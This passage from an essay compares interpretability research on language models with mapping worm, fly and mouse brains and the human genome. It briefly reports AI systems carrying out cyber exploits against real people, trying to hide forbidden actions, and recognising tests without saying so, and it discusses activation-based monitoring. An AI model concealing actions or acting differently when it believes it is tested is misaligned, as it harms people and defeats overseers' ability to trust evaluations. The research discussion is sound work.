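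| Write text to activate a neuron | Fired more strongly than on anything in 10 billion tokens |

The first result is the least impressive because random text is an easy comparison. The other two are hard to achieve with a description that merely sounds plausible. The substitution test applied only to strong activity, but Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect on the model in the top and bottom 3% of its range of activity. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

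Cammarata, who worked with them, thinks the field adopted dictionaries because it misread its early evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and blamed superposition. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, which left its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, the disagreement between dictionaries will matter much less, because neurons are part of the model and don't depend on how someone trained an autoencoder.

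### Why the laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders first. In March 2025 it reported that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activity, detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that decision while presenting thousands of new dictionaries, so the team evidently still considered them useful tools.

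By December 2025 the change went well beyond autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wanted to work on problems that matter directly for safety and suit the team's skills, and to measure their progress by experiment. They didn't think they needed a near-complete understanding of a model to have a large effect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence on the change was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

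Anthropic's team announced its own shift a year later, although some work on autoencoders continues there. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new autoencoder variant from the company's fellows programme. Lindsey says the team is focusing on work that will help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they can't wait for a full account of its mechanisms, which has proved hard to produce.

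Some newer tools translate activations directly into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training aims for accurate reconstruction, but a paragraph of text replaces the list of features.

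When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors its models in everyday use with systems based on tools that translate activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

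## Where the comparison with neural networks holds and where it fails

A language model is far easier to experiment on than a brain or a genome. But researchers disagree about what a model's parts are, and a map of one model may be of little use for the next.

| | Worm | Fly | Mouse | Human genome | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units known in advance? | Yes, cells | Yes, cells | Yes, cells | Letters yes, genes only partly | Weights and neurons yes, features no |
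| Independent check for errors | Glowing neurons in living worms | The images, and other flies' brains | The images | New sequencing for letters; proteins and other species for genes | Experiments on the model, but no known list of features |
| Human labour per unit | 200 to 400 hours per neuron | About half an hour per neuron | 7 to 100 hours per cortical axon | 106 minutes to label a gene from published papers | Almost none to label a feature; about 12 hours to explain an answer |
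| Reuse of the first map | High: every worm has the same neurons | High: most cell types recur | Low for single neurons | Very high: cheap sequencing depends on it | Uncertain: even two dictionaries for one model differ |
| Ease of intervention | Good, with lasers or light | Good, in specially bred flies | Harder: no other mouse has the same neurons | Good in cells, rarely possible in people | Very easy |
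| Explanation gained | Response to touch and a few other behaviours | Feeding, grooming, seeing motion, sense of direction | A wiring rule | Thousands of single-gene diseases, but not height | Single answers, for about a quarter of prompts tried |

The labour figures cover different tasks. Half an hour of work on a fly neuron produces a corrected shape but does not explain what the neuron does. The 12 hours for a language model produce an explanation of only one answer, and that figure assumes each attempt takes three hours.

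Biologists explained the most behaviour in the worm and the fly, where they could find a mapped neuron again in another animal and switch it off. In the mouse cortex they can't find the same neuron in a second animal, and the map has so far produced a general rule about wiring. A language model should be a good subject by that standard, because every copy has exactly the same parts and researchers can switch off any of them.

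### What made sequencing cheap

Sequencing costs fell so far partly because the target stayed the same, errors were measurable and customers kept buying. These conditions only partly hold for language models.

Any two people have nearly identical genomes, so one reference could serve everyone, but AI companies replace their best models within months. Checking every label in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features would take about 373 person-years, so it would take about 4,500 people to finish within a month, while the model was still current. Most of their work would lose its value when the next model came out, unless the labels carried over.

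An open model is a better target for mapping because a downloaded copy never changes. Researchers can share one for years, much as biologists share *C. elegans*. GPT-2 was about four years old when OpenAI labelled its neurons. But people who worry about dangerous behaviour mostly want to know about the newest and most capable models.

How well labels carry over from one model to another depends on how similar the models are inside. Some researchers expect training to produce similar features and circuits in different networks, an idea they call universality. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* describes interpretability as laborious work for specialists and suggests that transferring knowledge between models could speed it up greatly. It also warns that the meaning of an internal representation can shift even between stages of one model's training.

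Suppose a share s of the labels carries over to the next model, and software can match them at no cost. Checking the remaining labels then takes

(1 − s) × 373 person-years

About 96% of FlyWire's neurons kept their labels after comparison with the male fly. If the same share of labels carries over from one model to another, the second map takes 15 person-years. But two dictionaries for the same Llama model had only about 30% of their features in common, and two different models might well share fewer. If 30% of labels carry over, the second map takes 261 person-years.

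Algorithms may carry over between models better than the components that implement them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which circuits kept much the same algorithm during training and across model sizes, while their components changed. It also cites a study of sparse autoencoders in which individual features differed between training runs, but the subspaces (sets of related directions) they occupied were reproducible. A reference map for language models might therefore have to list algorithms and groups of features, which would be much harder for software to match than DNA letters.

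Errors are also harder to measure in neural networks. The genome project's software estimated the chance that each letter was wrong. For language models, the usual measure is how much of the whole model's activity a dictionary can reconstruct. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho, who founded the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this measure as something researchers can "hill climb on", meaning improve step by step.

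It may be the wrong hill. *Representation biases* (2025) questions a common assumption in neuroscience, that signals which account for more of the variation in activity are more important. Suppose a model's activations on an average token have a total squared size of 100, and a feature for planning a deception appears on one token in a million, with a strength of 5. Leaving the feature out adds 25 to the squared error on that token, so the average error per token rises by

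25 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000025

That is 0.000025% of the total. A researcher who judged dictionaries by reconstruction alone would hardly notice that the feature was missing.

Tests on individual labels are more promising. Tigges and colleagues measured how useful a neuron's description was by replacing the neuron's activity with activity guessed from the description. Researchers could turn such results into a quality score for every label. They would then have to calibrate the score by checking that labels with a predicted success rate of 90% correctly predict the results of nine out of ten new experiments.

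There is repeat demand, because every new model needs a safety check. But companies that want these checks need answers to particular questions, which they can often get without a map, as Google DeepMind's team did with its simple classifier for harmful prompts. This makes a complete map harder to justify paying for, even for a company that spends heavily on interpretability.

### Checking what machines have made

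Labelling a million features already costs only about $200. Most of the remaining cost is in checking whether the labels are right. Human work in biology also shifted towards checking. People traced the worm's neurons by hand, but in the fly they corrected neurons that software had traced, and gene curators increasingly accept or reject a program's suggestions. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected better tools to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it.

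Maps that can be made quickly are still useful because scientists can compare them. Scientific American reports that mapping a worm's wiring can now take less than a month. In the same article, Jeff Lichtman, the Harvard neuroscientist who co-wrote *From Pixels to Minds*, describes how he and others compared worms at eight stages of development. Young larvae had a lot of feedback in their wiring, while in older worms the signals ran more directly forward, a difference nobody could have learned from a single diagram. Interpretability researchers can make similar comparisons if a developer saves copies of a model during training.

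Lichtman also points out that a long process often fails even if each step is fairly reliable. If 20 steps each succeed 90% of the time, all of them succeed only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time

Automated labelling has fewer steps, but mistakes can pass unnoticed from one step to the next. The labelling model may write a fluent description even if the dictionary merges two features or the chosen passages leave out the weaker cases.

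In mathematics, software can do the checking as well. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to turn a 15,000-page proof into 43.1 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. No program can check 34 million feature labels this way, because nobody has formally defined what makes a label true.

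### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Even a perfectly accurate map may not lead to an explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple computers and Atari game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead towards this kind of description.

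Another team had already photographed the chip through a microscope and used software and human labelling, as in connectomics, to work out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) connect. That team's simulation was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as if they were three behaviours of an animal, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

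They also disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it in the "on" position, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

None of those 186 transistors is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong adds two numbers as it starts and the other games don't. Damaging the chip's adder will then stop only Donkey Kong. The label "Donkey Kong" would fit all the data collected so far, but anyone relying on it would wrongly expect other programs that add to keep working after the damage. Knowing that the part is an adder would let them predict those failures.

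The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | Result | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is one physical type, though some groups do have distinct jobs |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few strong preferences | The transistors shown don't directly control brightness |
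| Average the activity in small areas | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links between areas | Other links were wrong or missing |
| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

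Jonas and Kording needed a wiring diagram to simulate the chip, so they don't conclude that such diagrams are useless. They partly blame their experiments for how little they learned. A whole game uses many parts of the chip at once, so they would have learned more from disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation. A theory would have helped too, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them.

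Neuroscientists disagreed about how to interpret this. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip can also run many different programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Others at a workshop accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, and said it wasn't clear that current methods would ever reveal how the brain computes.

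Rafael Yuste of Columbia University argues in the Atlantic article *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners* that neuroscience has struggled because it couldn't watch whole circuits at once. This is a weak defence of its methods, because they failed on the chip even though Jonas and Kording could watch everything. John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins replies that moving from neurons to circuits repeats the mistake, because understanding doesn't automatically follow from more data about the parts.

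In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist and blogger vigji makes the objection that matters most for language models. Engineers keep the layers of a computer separate so that a game designer needn't think about transistors. Brains and trained networks have no such separation. Training adjusts each part of a network according to how it affects the whole network's performance, so the parts often correspond to things in the outside world. Researchers have found many more interpretable parts in trained networks than Jonas and Kording found in the chip.

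But language models also contain some general-purpose machinery. For instance, a model can learn that if B followed A earlier in a text, B is likely to follow A again, even for words it never saw together in training. A researcher who tested the circuit that does this only on poems might repeat the Donkey Kong mistake and label it "refrains in poetry".

Researchers have made similar mistakes with real networks. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The researchers collected the sentences that most activated one neuron and found a convincing pattern, but when they used a different dataset, other kinds of sentence activated it most.

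Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience methods on trained networks rather than on a chip, because trained networks share more of the brain's basic properties. Such tests have already cast doubt on some familiar assumptions. For example, neuroscientists long assumed that neurons with strong, specific preferences were especially important, but in artificial networks such preferences matter much less than expected and can even accompany worse performance.

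### Random DNA and random weights

On the chip, the methods mostly missed functions that existed. Methods can also find functions that don't exist, and random controls test for this. In two such controls, reversed human DNA was active in yeast, and automated labels fitted a language model with random weights about as well as a trained one.

A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, can fail in the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper in which the highlights barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

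Random controls are much easier to run on neural networks than on genomes. Building 100,000 letters of reversed DNA and inserting it into cells is a research project in itself, but anyone with a model's weights can quickly randomise a copy and repeat the whole analysis.

As with scrambled DNA, there is no single correct baseline for a language model. Researchers could randomise all the model's weights, or keep the learned list of numbers for each token and randomise the rest. The second version would probably produce better labels, because related words would still start out with similar numbers. Researchers should therefore report what they randomised, and preferably try more than one version.

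### The case for optimism

Ho calls researchers' access to a neural network "perfect" and contrasts it with the struggle to get any signal from a single neuron in a brain. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add that researchers can record the training process as well as the finished network. They see complexity as the main obstacle, since nothing about the process is hidden.

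Neural networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. Measuring how worm neurons affect each other took 113 engineered and unhealthy worms. A researcher can run the same text through a language model twice, changing one neuron the second time, and see the effect on every later neuron. If everything else stays the same, any difference must come from that change. A failed experiment wastes few resources, and other laboratories that have the weights can repeat any experiment exactly.

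The fly's wiring diagram leaves out many values that affect what its circuits do. A language model's weights include the corresponding values, and the model has no neuropeptides or undiscovered receptors. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". He is right about the difference, but much of it makes artificial networks easier to study.

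Ho agreed when his interviewer suggested a parallel with the Human Genome Project, and said his company thinks about it a lot. They discussed reading DNA first and editing it later, and Ho hopes to remove harmful behaviour from models by changing them directly. The parallel is also encouraging because the genome became useful long before anyone understood it as a whole. Geneticists found the gene behind Miller syndrome by comparing people's DNA, without a theory of the disease. Similarly, an investigator might find an important feature by comparing a model's activity when it misbehaves with its activity on ordinary requests, without understanding the rest of the model.

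The interview's host says Ho expects people to fully decode neural networks by 2028. That timeline looks too optimistic. Attribution graphs gave insight into only a minority of prompts, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since prioritized nearer-term goals. Sequencing the last 8% of the human genome took nearly two decades, even though biologists knew roughly how much was missing.

### The case for doubt

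Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. They argue that language models are complex systems whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. They think trying to explain a model neuron by neuron is as misguided as trying to predict the weather by tracing every molecule.

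They also argue that if an explanation short enough to keep in mind covered everything an advanced model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same things. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much.

This is a strong argument against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model. But it doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours, such as biologists' explanation of the worm's response to touch. People can also use a long explanation without memorising it, as they do with a gene database. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about rare cases. A short explanation has to leave out exceptions, and the risks are often in those exceptions, as with the hidden receiver in the night light.

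Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That description is no longer fair, because Anthropic's tools have since revealed that a model had identified a situation as a test without saying so in its output, and the company uses related tools to monitor its models. But these tools translate activity into text without first mapping the model's parts, so their success supports the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which starts from patterns across many neurons.

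Around the start of 2020, Nautilus asked Lichtman whether people would ever have a holistic understanding of the brain, and he said no. He compared the brain to New York City, where plenty of data is available but too much happens at once for anyone to say they "get" the city. He thinks scientists should aim to describe the brain and use the description to form hypotheses.

Lichtman's doubt is not a reason to stop making maps, and he has spent much of his career making them. In the interview, which Scientific American republished from Knowable Magazine, he called it "really an unfair description" to dismiss the worm's diagram because nobody fully understands the worm. Someone can find their way around New York, or work out why a particular train was late, without understanding the whole city. But understanding parts of a model isn't enough to support a claim that it will never lie.

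Simon and colleagues also think that a fully detailed map would be of little use. They want a theory of how networks learn that would predict a network's broad properties and leave out most of its details, somewhat as physics does for a gas. Such a theory could help make AI safer, but the work they describe emphasises accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees for the worst case. An auditor looking for a rare, dangerous response would still have to examine the particular model.

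*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, an article by Krakauer and colleagues, argues that examining or disturbing parts of a brain isn't enough to explain behaviour, partly because nobody knows in advance which level of organisation matters. It recommends that neuroscientists study the behaviour carefully before they look for its causes. Interpretability researchers could follow this advice with little effort by testing a model on many versions of a task before tracing a circuit. Such tests might have shown earlier that the Chinchilla components depended on the format.

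### Rules of inference from neuroscience

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that neuroscience and interpretability research both study systems whose design favours performance over transparency, so interpretability researchers can borrow methods from neuroscience. Hu and colleagues propose borrowing its standards of evidence as well. They set out five principles for inferring how a network works, and also warn that results generally depend on how researchers measure them. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The result can depend on how they altered the input and how they score the output.

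One principle is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from a group of neurons after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it. A study of only the selective neurons would have missed the information carried by the rest. For language models, this means testing whether neurons, features or larger groups best explain a given behaviour, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

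Researchers also need to distinguish information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. Scientists can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

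Even an intervention can mislead. When scientists briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other circuits, so it didn't prove that the region was essential. Similarly, when researchers switch off an attention head, one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to say what operation a part performs and to predict what should and shouldn't change when they disturb it. This requirement would have ruled out the label "Donkey Kong transistor", which doesn't name an operation.

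The next step is to work out how the parts depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other, which would have been unclear from either experiment alone.

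Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold in other conditions or models, and reconsidering the choice of unit if they don't. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly recommends studying several levels at once and investigating when the results conflict.

These principles would rule out many weak claims, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough, and following all of them would make each explanation more work. Researchers could test whether they help by using systems with known answers. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) does this for models of a simulated zebrafish. One model recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between two groups of neurons. Another, with fewer constraints, did not, and had more than 30 times the error in its connections. Interpretability researchers could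 run a similar trial by building a circuit into a network and asking another team to find it. The second team shouldn't know the answer, because, as Lindsay warns, researchers who do may credit their method with a discovery that partly came from what they already knew.
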